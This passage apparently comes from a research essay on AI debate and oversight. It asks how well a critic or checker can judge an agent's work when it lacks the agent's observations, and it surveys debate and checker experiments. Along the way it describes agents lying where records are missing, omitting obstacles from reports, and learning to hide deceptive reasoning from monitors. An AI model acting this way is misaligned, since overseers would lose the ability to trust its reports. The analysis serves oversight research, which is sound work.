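A critic can therefore do a lot with proof that the evidence exists. Suppose the judge thinks a saved copy is as likely to exist as not, and the critic produces a file listing with the copy's name, size and date. The agent's silence then counts decisively against it, even though the critic hasn't read the log. An agent with a clean log will show it to avoid that conclusion, so either way the judge learns whether the deletion was right. In a case like this, knowing that the evidence exists helps the critic as much as having seen it.

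The agent must still be able to retrieve the evidence, though. A record that the agent once opened the log doesn't show that it has the log now, and a judge who treated failure to produce the log as proof of guilt could punish an honest agent because the server routinely deletes old logs. The copy also has to be verifiable, or a dishonest agent could answer the critic's challenge by inventing one. If the agent shows only an excerpt, the critic needs to know the log's full length to point out that most of it is missing.

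### Which side should have to prove its case?

Both sides may often lack evidence, though one is much more likely to have it. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties works better even when the investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. Shin attributes this advantage to the burden of proof. By deciding in advance which party must prove its case, the arbitrator can learn something even when neither party seems to have proved anything.

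For example, suppose one fact decides a dispute and is equally likely to favour the agent or the critic. The agent has a 90% chance of holding evidence of it, and the critic, independently, has a 30% chance. Each shows evidence that helps its own side and hides evidence that doesn't. The chance that neither shows anything is 10% if the fact favours the agent, because the agent must lack evidence, and 70% if it favours the critic, because the critic must lack it. So if neither shows anything, the judge should rule for the critic even though the critic has proved nothing, because the odds are 7 to 1 that the fact favours the critic.

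A judge who follows this rule is wrong only when the fact favours the agent and the agent can't prove it, which happens in 5% of all disputes. Raising the critic's chance of having evidence from 30% to 60% leaves the error at 5%, as would removing all of the critic's evidence. Raising that chance reduces the error only above 90%, when the critic becomes better informed than the agent and the judge should start treating the critic's silence as more suspicious than the agent's. If the critic always has the evidence, the error is zero. Shin (1996), in a working-paper version with the same title, likewise finds increasing returns to improving a party's information.

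This is a good reason not to assume that every extra observation given to a critic makes debate more reliable. If the agent nearly always has the evidence and can't falsify it, the judge can require the agent to prove its case. But all the remaining errors in the example fall on agents that behaved well and lost their records. The judge also has to know how often the agent has evidence, and an agent would benefit from seeming to have it less often than it does.

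Economists disagree about whether opposed parties serve a judge better than a neutral investigator. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models the adversarial approach as a comparison of the most favourable evidence from each party, and the inquisitorial approach as an average of all the evidence in a sample. The parties are better informed but the investigator is neutral, and neither approach is always better. For an agent's work, the comparable choice is between an opposing critic and a checker with no stake in the verdict.

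### Does a critic make the agent more open?

In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) find that whether an agent discloses more when it faces an opponent depends on the costs of disclosure and concealment. In their model, each party may have verifiable evidence, and the parties' evidence is separate, meaning that one party's evidence would give no information about the other's to someone who already knew the truth.

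If a party loses nothing by showing or hiding evidence, a rival has no effect on what it discloses. An agent that wants the judge to think well of it will try to make the best impression it can with its own evidence, whatever the critic adds. It therefore shows exactly what it would have shown without a critic, and the only extra evidence the judge gets is the critic's own.

Showing evidence may harm the agent, for instance by revealing a trade secret. The agent then withholds evidence that is only mildly favourable, and the judge, hearing nothing, thinks worse of the agent's case than it deserves. When a critic also holds evidence, the agent expects that evidence to bring the judge's opinion closer to the truth, which here means improving it. The agent therefore has less reason to disclose its own evidence, and discloses less than it would have alone. Kartik and colleagues show that two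 opposed parties can serve the judge less well than one.

When hiding evidence carries a penalty, the effect reverses, and the critic's evidence makes the agent disclose more. An agent that is undecided about disclosing knows that its silence would leave the judge with too high an opinion of its case, and that the critic's evidence would probably lower that opinion, so silence becomes less attractive. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which a US regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of deaths and injuries. A developer could similarly audit a sample of debates afterwards and penalise agents that had withheld evidence.

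The result for costless evidence depends on the parties holding separate evidence. Kartik and colleagues note that rivals with identical evidence affect each other's disclosures even without disclosure costs. An agent that knows the critic has the same log gains nothing by hiding the billing queries, since the critic will show them anyway. If the critic has only its own search of the company's code, the agent doesn't have this reason to disclose the queries.

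### When the parties can lie

The economic models discussed so far rely on verifiable evidence, but an agent's report can be false. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) allow for this by letting news sources misreport the facts, though a source loses more the bigger its lie. In their model, two sources with opposite biases know the facts exactly, and a reader has to choose between two actions.

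If the reader could verify the reports, two opposed sources would always lead the reader to the right action. When sources can lie but lose something by doing so, a second source can expose the first one's lies but can also tell its own. Sanesi and Vaccari find that adding the second source benefits the reader if that source loses enough by lying. Two evenly matched sources also serve the reader better than one, at least in the outcomes that the paper's method selects from the many possible. A single source can sometimes do better still, because a sufficiently sceptical reader can get almost the whole truth from it. The single source corresponds to consultancy in debate experiments, where one AI argues to the judge without an opponent.

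The comparison suggests that a developer should penalize critics for inventing flaws. It is less informative about critics who lack the agent's observations, since both sources in the model see everything. Sanesi and Vaccari also treat the penalty for lying as fixed, as if set by the law or a source's reputation. In a debate, much of what deters lying is the risk that the opponent will expose it. If the critic can't see the log, the agent risks less by lying about it. The critic still takes a risk by lying about the log, because the agent may have a copy to show the judge.

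## What do debate experiments with hidden information show?

Experiments that hide a text from the judge show how much an informed critic helps a judge who knows less. They give only indirect evidence about a critic that hasn't seen what its opponent has. Two experiments from 2025 withheld the evidence from one debater. The critic was still useful, but probably for a reason that doesn't apply to the deleted table.

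### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited people for every role, including members of New York University's debate team. The debates were about hard reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. Only the debaters had read the long science-fiction stories the questions were about, so the judges could rarely guess the answers. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Debaters could make any claim, but each could quote only 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations for the judge. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

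When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and keep the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after a consultancy, while an AI judge that read the story itself scored 92.5%. Researchers were still using this design in late 2025, for instance in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025).

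The critic in these experiments could read the whole story, so if its opponent quoted a misleading line, it could look for one that corrected the impression. Even so, Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of the judges' mistakes in debates to an honest debater who missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A critic that had never read the story would miss such evidence every time. If its contribution were worth nothing, the judge would be left with something like consultancy. Human judges were 10 points less accurate with consultancy than with debate in both experiments, and AI judges were 22 points less accurate.

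The loss could grow as AIs become better at arguing. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Training an agent to win debates should make it more persuasive, which is safe only if the critic can answer its arguments.

An informed critic may help mainly by showing the judge more evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests this with "double consultancy", in which two AIs argue for opposite answers but never see each other's arguments. The judge was about 77% accurate, close to its accuracy in debate, compared with 68% when it heard a single consultant. Either the debaters failed to refute each other or the judge learned little from their refutations. Either way, most of the benefit came from hearing the evidence for each side,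 which a blind critic can't supply.

### Debates in which the judge sees everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared three tasks in which the judge couldn't see an article with six in which it saw everything the debaters saw, such as maths and logic questions. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also had the judge answer alone. When the article was hidden, debate clearly improved on the judge's own answers, except with the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden, it helped little or not at all.

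They also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to an agent defending its own action. When an opponent argued against that answer, judges were much better at rejecting it if it was wrong and somewhat worse at accepting it if it was right. On the hidden-article tasks, where the AI chose correctly 88% of the time, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent. In terms of the earlier formula, even an informed critic defeats some true claims as well as exposing false ones, and true claims can far outnumber false ones.

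A blind critic, like a critic in the tasks with nothing hidden, has no evidence that the judge lacks. Two papers from 2026 examine when such a critic can still help.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge sees a problem and a proposed solution and decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and paired five strong debater models with weaker judges. They scored the judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

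Adding a critic raised the score by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. The largest pair of Qwen models gained 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions. The other two pairs showed no reliable change.

The paper proposes that a critic helps if it can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions. The judges also became less careful when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. Because both requirements failed in both pairs, five pairs aren't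 enough to show whether one matters more than the other.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update by the same researchers, gives some reason to doubt that even the successful judges were checking much. The judge in the largest Qwen pair identified 87.5% of the cases where the critic was right, but only 46.6% of those where it was wrong. Some of that gap may arise because a good critic mostly fails on hard questions, but the researchers suspect that the judge was "rubber stamping" the critic's view. Removing every rebuttal also left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that improved.

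A commenter on the update objected that this isn't adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposed solution. The objection seems right. The experiments show that a weak judge benefits from one independent opinion from a more capable model. They provide less evidence about a critic rewarded for finding fault, which could easily mislead a judge that copies it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a private document. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with a consultant. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not a statistically significant drop), and the small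 model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

The paper suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, whereas the human judges did not. The debaters' advantage over the human judges therefore came partly from knowing more, even though no text was hidden from them.

### What advantage does a blind critic have?

A critic that sees only the delete command and the agent's report has the same evidence as the judge, so it can be more accurate than the judge only by reasoning better. If nothing in the text distinguishes a false report from a true one, even a far more intelligent critic can only guess, and a judge that copies the critic's answer will be guessing too.

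This argument implies that a blind critic should be nearly useless for claims about private evidence. The two experiments that withheld evidence from one debater partly test this.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, studied systems that search for documents before answering a question. The search may return the wrong documents, and the model may then repeat their errors. In their design, a proponent answers from the retrieved documents, while a challenger answers from memory without seeing them. Each reads the other's previous answer and may revise its own, and after three rounds a judge picks one. The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, played every role. The researchers then ran a version in which all the agents had the documents. They used 500 questions from each of six collections:

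| Questions | No debate about the answer | Challenger has no documents | All agents have the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 38.2% | 36.8% | 35.2% |
| TriviaQA | 57.2% | 60.8% | 57.4% |
| PopQA | 39.6% | 38.6% | 37.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 16.0% | 28.8% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA | 28.2% | 30.8% | 30.0% |
| StrategyQA | 64.6% | 69.2% | 68.2% |

Accuracy was higher on all six collections when the challenger couldn't see the documents. Hu and colleagues think agents with equal access tend to accept what the documents say instead of questioning it. If they are right, full access can make a critic worse by leading it into the same mistakes as its opponent.

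The evidence for this is modest. The difference was four or five questions out of 500 on three of the collections, and it was large only on 2WikiMultihopQA. Giving "all agents" the documents may also have changed what the judge saw, so the challenger's access may not have been the only thing that changed. On NQ and PopQA, the system did best with no debate about the answer.

The blind challenger still helped, probably mainly through its memory. On questions where the retrieved documents didn't contain the right answer, adding the debate raised accuracy from 12.5% to 29.0% on TriviaQA and from 7.1% to 19.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The challenger had evidence of its own because it had learned many facts about films, places and people in training, but no model has learned the contents of a company's query log this way.

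In one published exchange, the challenger's memory failed when it was asked whom the character Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. It answered Jackie Burkhart. The proponent replied that one of its documents said Laurie Forman. The challenger had never seen the document, but it changed its answer to Laurie Forman and described the document's claim as a real plot point. The proponent was telling the truth here, but the challenger would have been no better able to resist an invented document. The experiment didn't test that case, because the proponents were misled by bad search results rather than instructed to deceive.

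Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, came closer to testing deception by putting false facts into the documents. Each of the 600 questions came with a passage, and half of the passages contained an altered fact, such as an Iranian census dated 1966 instead of 2006. A defender read the passage and argued that it was reliable. The critic saw only the question and argued that the passage was misleading. If the judge sided with the critic, the system gave the model's answer from memory, or no answer if the model was less than 90% confident in it.

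With GPT-4o in every role, the system correctly answered 54.5% of the questions with altered passages, compared with 45.3% for a more conventional five-round debate. On genuine passages, the new system did slightly worse, at 94.7% against 96.0%. The improvement on altered passages was much larger with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where accuracy rose from 21.0% to 49.9%.

It is hard to say how much of this came from blinding the critic, because the conventional debate also had no confidence rule and let its judge read the passage. GPT-4o's score is also higher than the 50% that Zhou and colleagues give for an ideal system that relies on memory exactly when the passage is false, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an ordinary discussion among three copies of the model was more accurate overall than the new system.

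GPT-4o's system was right 70% of the time when the altered figure was furthest from the truth, but only 47% when it was closest. A critic working from memory can more easily notice an absurd date than a slightly wrong one. When Zhou and colleagues tested models without debate, on facts the models had learned poorly or not at all, the models accepted the altered passage more than 70% of the time, even when the change was extreme.

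The opening argument therefore needs a correction. A critic needs some evidence that the judge lacks, but it doesn't have to be the evidence its opponent holds. For public facts, a capable model's memory may be enough. For a private log, the critic would need another source, such as the company's code, and it would still be weakest against a plausible lie. For example, an agent could hide one billing query by reporting a log that looked ordinary.

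### Can the judge make up the difference?

If the critic can't tell which claims are false, the judge could check a few itself, but a small experiment with three invented worlds suggests that this can backfire. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about the worlds, and both had a page-long description. The judge had no description, but it could ask another model a limited number of times whether the text supported a particular claim. That model could answer only yes, no or not addressed.

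With no questions allowed, a judge of the same size as the debaters picked the dishonest side in only 1.9% of 318 debates. The error rate rose to 8.8% with one question and 9.4% with two, and was still 5.3% with five. It fell to zero with twenty questions, but that result comes from only 39 debates. A much smaller judge made more errors throughout, and it also did worse with a few questions than with none.

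Sometimes the judge asked about a claim by the honest debater that was essentially true but included a detail missing from the text. The model that received the question answered "no", and the judge turned against the honest debater. This was partly an error by the answering model, which should have replied that the text didn't address the detail. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater about everything else. The smaller judge mostly made this second mistake, so a more capable judge might avoid it.

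The judge in this experiment had to choose which claims to check without having read the text, but in the cat-or-dog game, a debater who could see the photograph chose the pixel. A critic that has seen the evidence can direct a single check to the claim that matters, and the low error rate with no questions suggests that it can often win without any check. If the critic hasn't seen the evidence either, neither it nor the judge knows which claim to check.

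### Why seeing everything may not be enough

Even a critic with all the evidence can fail against an obfuscated argument, like the one about water pipes that Barnes couldn't refute. Suppose a research agent reports that a new training method works surprisingly well, and the critic has every observation from the project's hundred steps. The result conflicts with much of what the critic knows, so it is fairly sure that one of the steps contains an error, but it can't find which. It can tell the judge only that there must be an error somewhere. The judge learns little from this, because a critic could say the same about a surprising result that was true.

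Here the critic lacks reasoning ability, and more evidence won't necessarily make up for that. Cross-examination may not help either, because the agent may know that its conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial remedy in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. The agent breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the critic gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. The agent must then choose a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low and say which, and the debate continues about that claim. In the research example, the critic might rate each of the hundred steps as 99% likely to be sound. If the errors are independent, the whole argument is only 37% likely to be sound. An agent that also can't find the flaw will gain little by disputing any single estimate.

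The critic could treat an honest agent's argument in the same way. The method therefore relies on the stability assumption that a true answer has some supporting argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the critic's estimates. An argument based on several independent experiments that point to the same result may meet this condition, but a long chain of steps that must all be right may not.

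But prover-estimator debate doesn't make up for evidence the critic can't see. Suppose the agent in the deleted-table case falsely claims that no line of the log mentions the table, and splits this into one claim about each half of the log. Only one half mentions the table. A critic with the log can rate the claim about that half as certainly false and the other as certainly true, but a critic without it might give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The agent knows which claim is true, so it can object that the critic's estimate for that claim is too low, and the judge will agree.

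## How often do AI checkers err when part of the agent's record is missing?

Researchers have rarely hidden evidence from one of two debaters, but they often hide it from checkers. The checkers' error rates give some idea of how much worse a critic would do without that evidence. The most direct test is Sheshanarayana and Goli's, introduced earlier, which changes only the checker's view of the agent's work.

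The study used 2,203 cases from four benchmarks, with seven models from Google, OpenAI and Meta as checkers. Depending on the benchmark, the checker had to decide whether one step was correct, whether a whole run was safe, which of two runs was better, or whether an agent had done what its user asked without obeying instructions planted by an outsider. The checkers judged each case from the full record, from a version with part of it hidden, and from a version with that part put back. A visible marker replaced the hidden part, showing the checker that something was missing.

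The marker replaced a bundle of operations, work attributed to a sub-agent, or the early history of the task. When it replaced the early history, recent events stayed visible, including the last tool call and its result.

The table shows how many verdicts that were correct with the complete record became wrong or disappeared. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Hidden part | Correct verdicts lost | Became wrong | Became no verdict | Losses recovered when the part was restored |
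|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled operations | 31.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% | 87.9% |
| Delegated work | 30.9% | 13.2% | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| Shortened history | 20.3% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 79.8% |

Overall, restoring the record recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived.

Some of the verdicts were probably lost only because a model may change its answer when asked again. In a test of two models on two benchmarks, asking again with the same part of the record missing recovered 23–33% of the lost verdicts. Adding the names and order of the missing actions, without their details or results, recovered 34–54%, and restoring the exact record recovered 74–83%. So a checker gains something from knowing which actions the agent took, such as opening a log, but much more from the full record of what it did and saw.

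The main results also suggest that instability explains only a minority of the losses. With bundled operations, 31% of the originally correct verdicts were wrong or missing while the part was hidden, and about 7% were still wrong or missing after the researchers restored everything.

Small gaps in the record caused much of the loss in correct verdicts. In the same two-model test, checkers lost 17–24% of their correct verdicts when about a quarter of the evidence in the selected part of the record was hidden, and 21–31% when three quarters was hidden. The marker itself may have led some checkers away from the correct verdict, regardless of what it hid.

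Even with the complete record, the checkers mostly scored between 51% and 66% on the safety benchmark, where guessing would score 50%. Some of the correct verdicts they lost when part of the record was missing must therefore have been lucky.

### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

Whether a checker gave a wrong verdict or none depended largely on its instructions. The researchers tried four ways of checking, with these results for bundled operations:

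| Way of checking | Became wrong | Became no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| First decide whether the evidence is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Ask for a hidden part if necessary | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Decide whether the evidence is sufficient, then review that judgment | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The second and last methods in the table produced most of the missing verdicts, as expected, since only they offered "abstain" as an answer. Direct judging lost the fewest correct verdicts in total, but nearly all of its failures were confident mistakes, which don't alert the developer to look further as a missing verdict would.

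The mistakes also tended to favour the agent. On the two benchmarks where a verdict amounts to approval or rejection, direct checkers approved 41.3% of the bad runs they had correctly rejected with the complete record, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had correctly approved. A likely reason is that the hidden part often contained the evidence of misbehaviour, and the rest looked normal.

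An error rate like this would make passing a check much weaker evidence that a run is good. Suppose a checker catches 90% of bad runs when it sees everything, and never rejects a good one. If it lost 41.3% of those catches, it would catch only 53% of bad runs. By the earlier arithmetic, passing the check would then multiply the odds that a run is good by about 2 instead of 10.

### Asking for records and thinking longer

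One checker could request one hidden part of the record per case, and was told to do so only if it needed that part to decide. It made a request in 37.4% of cases. It approved fewer bad runs than the direct checker (26.2% against 41.3%) but rejected about twice as many good ones (13.1% against 6.6%). For all three kinds of hiding, it lost more correct verdicts in total than the direct checker. The comparison is imperfect because each method started from its own set of correct verdicts.

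The benefit of letting a checker ask for missing evidence varied greatly between models. On the benchmark with planted instructions, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 95.2% of its correct verdicts on bundled operations when it had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient, presumably by abstaining in most cases. It lost only 3.4% when it could ask for the missing part. GPT-OSS 120B did worse when it could ask, losing 55.7% instead of 41.7%. Across all the benchmarks, about half of its failures when it could ask were missing verdicts, although it was instructed not to abstain. Access on request therefore depends on a model that asks when it needs to and can use the answer.

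Further deliberation without new evidence made the checker's judgments worse overall. When a checker reviewed its own first judgment, it corrected 8.7% of those that were wrong or missing, but made 28.5% of the right ones wrong or missing. It seems to have mostly withdrawn correct verdicts without replacing them, since missing verdicts rose sharply while wrong ones fell slightly. This fits the earlier argument that a critic can't work out what is in an unseen log by reasoning alone.

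### Seeing the actions but not their results

Sheshanarayana and Goli hid the agent's actions along with its observations. A critic in a debate would normally see the actions. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) includes a test closer to that situation. Its agents looked up patients' records and ordered tests and drugs in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri took 193 correct trajectories and made 416 faulty copies, each with a single error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order placed without the required laboratory check. Six AI judges then assessed the originals and the copies with different amounts of evidence.

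Ghafouri measured how much more often a judge flagged a faulty run than the correct run it came from. This is the same quantity as *p* − *f* in the earlier formula, which determines how strongly training would reward good behaviour. The figures below are averages for judges told to check each step:

| What the judge saw | *p* − *f*, final answer unchanged by the error | *p* − *f*, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
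|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |

The last two rows roughly compare a critic that sees only actions with one that has full access. For errors that left the answer unchanged, a rough calculation from the table suggests that the judges flagged 85–88% of faulty runs in both cases. Most of the improvement came from flagging fewer correct runs. A judge that sees an order for potassium but not the patient's potassium level has reason to be suspicious whether or not the order was right.

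Hiding whole stretches of work thus made checkers too trusting, while hiding only the results seems to have made them too suspicious.

Observations helped most when the agent misreported a value from a patient's record, which is the error most like lying about a query log. Seeing the real responses raised *p* − *f* by 0.64 for these errors, but they were still the hardest to catch. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge had detected that the reported value contradicted the record but approved the run anyway.

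Checkers that see only a final report can appear more useful than they are. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated customer-support agent, such as a refund issued without checking that the customer was eligible. Some types of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. A mid-sized model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty work from correct work.

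When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. The instructions account for part of this, since *p* − *f* was 0.69 instead of 1 when the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply. A smaller model flagged all 100 correct runs despite seeing every step, which suggests that the full record is of little use to a checker that can't interpret it.

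OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol says that in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This kind of omission is especially hard to spot in a final report. In the deleted-table case, an agent might try to open the query log, get an error because the file was gone, and report only that it found no sign of the table being used. That report could be true but misleading. A critic that saw the error message could show this at once, but a critic with only the report wouldn't know there was an obstacle to ask about.

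A more capable checker doesn't necessarily make up for missing evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested how well three judges found claims that a source text didn't support. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each judge's score was the average of the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it passed, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it.

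Kumar and colleagues at Hosho also had a model revise its answers using a judge's complaints. On a test of following instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% when the judge couldn't see the task, but rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without any complaints. Complaints from a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the share nearly as much. The model revised individual answers and wasn't trained on the complaints, but the results give some reason to worry about training an agent on objections from a critic that can't see the task.

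The judges kept 98% of their ability to find errors when they saw only the most relevant 11% of the source. But someone has to pick out that 11%, and a critic who has seen none of the source would struggle to do so.

### Code reviewers and the rest of the repository

In code review, unlike in the deleted-table case, much of the relevant evidence still exists. A reviewer can read the surrounding code and run tests, even without a record of how the agent worked. OpenAI reports that its code reviewer found more problems and made fewer mistaken complaints when it could use tools across the whole repository and run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the company's reviewer, Trębacz (2025) also reported that context from the whole repository was significantly better than the changed lines alone.

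The gain from added context can be much smaller. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding nearby and similar code raised a reviewer's score by 3.76 percentage points when it listed every issue, and by 1.16 points when it named only the main one. *AACR-Bench* (2026) reports that reviewers got almost no help from code that a search tool had wrongly judged relevant. Kumar and colleagues found that a plausible but wrong source document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

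A checker may guess what missing code does. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) had AI verifiers predict whether a proposed repair would pass its tests, without running them. Some errors arose because the verifier lacked an outside library's source code and guessed what a function did from its name.

In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reviewer that already has the repository also benefits from the agent's trajectory. They collected 339 pieces of agent-written code and had a model compare each with a reference solution and list the problems, 882 in total. Reviewers found 23.0% of the problems without the trajectory and 25.9% with it. The trajectory helped in four of six set-ups and slightly hurt in the other two, where the strongest agent had written the code.

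The gain was small partly because reviewers opened only about 10% of the trajectory's text. When they first had to turn the trajectory into a list of specific questions to investigate, they found 30.4% of the problems. For the 51 problems that explained why the code failed its official tests, the share they found rose from 22.9% without the trajectory to 40.4%.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the agent's observations. Reviewers without the trajectory also lacked the description of the task, and reviewers who got only the user's and agent's messages found 29.0% of the problems. A reviewer who can run the code can reproduce many of the observations anyway, but not what the agent saw in a log that has since been overwritten.

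AI reviewers with the whole repository spend most of their turns reading and searching it, and they rarely run the code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers a full copy of each project and checked whether they found bugs that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important comments, but it ran code in fewer than one in ten of its turns. Across the models tested, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times higher if it was visible in the changed lines. This is a correlation, and bugs that span several files may be harder to find, but it suggests that giving a critic full access doesn't ensure that it looks in the right place.

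### Checkers are not critics

These checkers weren't rewarded for exposing faults, and no agent answered their objections, so debaters may err at different rates.

Missing verdicts would probably be less common among critics, because a critic that says nothing is likely to lose. It would have to concede or make an accusation that it can't support. In its reply, the agent could then help the judge by producing the missing record or mislead the judge by inventing one.

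The agents in these studies also weren't trying to exploit gaps in the record. Sheshanarayana and Goli chose which parts to hide regardless of whether the run was good or bad, and Ghafouri and Mohammadi inserted the faults themselves. An agent trained through debate could learn to lie only where the record is missing, so the losses could be larger than those measured in these studies.

A critic could also be more useful than a checker because it is rewarded for finding fault. The judges that noticed a false value in a patient's record and approved the run anyway were not rewarded for objecting. A critic with the same evidence would win the debate by pointing to the value.

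## Should the critic also see the agent's reasoning and reports?

Full access covers the agent's observations but not its reasoning, its activations or its commentary on the work, and a developer could share those too. The critic will see some of the agent's commentary either way, because it has to respond to the argument the agent makes to the judge. The developer has to decide how much more the critic should read, and whether it should read any of it before examining the evidence.

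### What the agent's thoughts can reveal

If an agent deletes a table after a quick look at a log, its reasoning might show whether it was careless or wanted the table gone, which the log doesn't show. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading an AI's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, although they expect some misbehaviour to go unnoticed. Anthropic considers reading the reasoning complementary to checking actions. The reasoning may reveal a model's intentions when its actions look harmless, and a checker may still block the actions of a model that hides its intentions.

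Irving and colleagues go further and propose letting each debater read the other's earlier activations. Two chess players see the same board but not each other's thoughts. Because neither can work out every possible move, chess has something in common with games of hidden information, and this makes perfect play harder to learn. Sharing activations would make the debate more like one AI playing against itself.

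A critic that discovers a lie this way may have no evidence to refute it, but the discovery can be enough if the judge can check one claim. If the blindfolded Bob could tell from Alice's activations which colour she knew to be false, he could reveal that pixel and win without seeing the photograph. Similarly, a critic that hadn't read the query log could tell the judge which of the agent's claims to check against a saved copy. Shared activations could make up for some missing observations, but only if the agent is lying deliberately and the evidence still exists.

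The 2018 paper proposes sharing activations but doesn't test the idea. Irving and colleagues anticipate that Alice might learn during training to produce activations that manipulate Bob, so they would treat the shared activations as fixed inputs that training couldn't adjust directly to influence Bob. Training could still reward Alice for choices that happen to leave Bob less to find.

Written reasoning has a similar weakness. If the critic wins whenever the agent writes down that it is lying, the agent does better by lying without writing it down, and the developer loses a useful warning. Korbak and colleagues warn that the ability to read an AI's intentions may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming less informative, partly because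 models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), also expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

### Three judges with different evidence

The comparison by Setia and colleagues comes close to testing what happens when a checker that can inspect the evidence also gets the agent's account. In each environment, three judges used the same AI model and the same definition of harm. The trajectory judge read the user's instruction, the agent's tool calls and its final message. The environment judge could only inspect the environment the agent had worked in, and the combined judge had both kinds of evidence.

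In the first environment, agents with command-line access did things such as copying private files, recording keystrokes and damaging documents. In the second, agents used a web browser to steal passwords and card details or tamper with the user's saved data. The third was OS-Harm, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. People had labelled each of its episodes safe or unsafe by reading the trajectory, which may favour the trajectory judge.

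| Environment | Harms | Trajectory judge | Environment judge | Combined judge | Trajectory or environment judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 44 | 30 | 39 | 40 of 43 | 41 |
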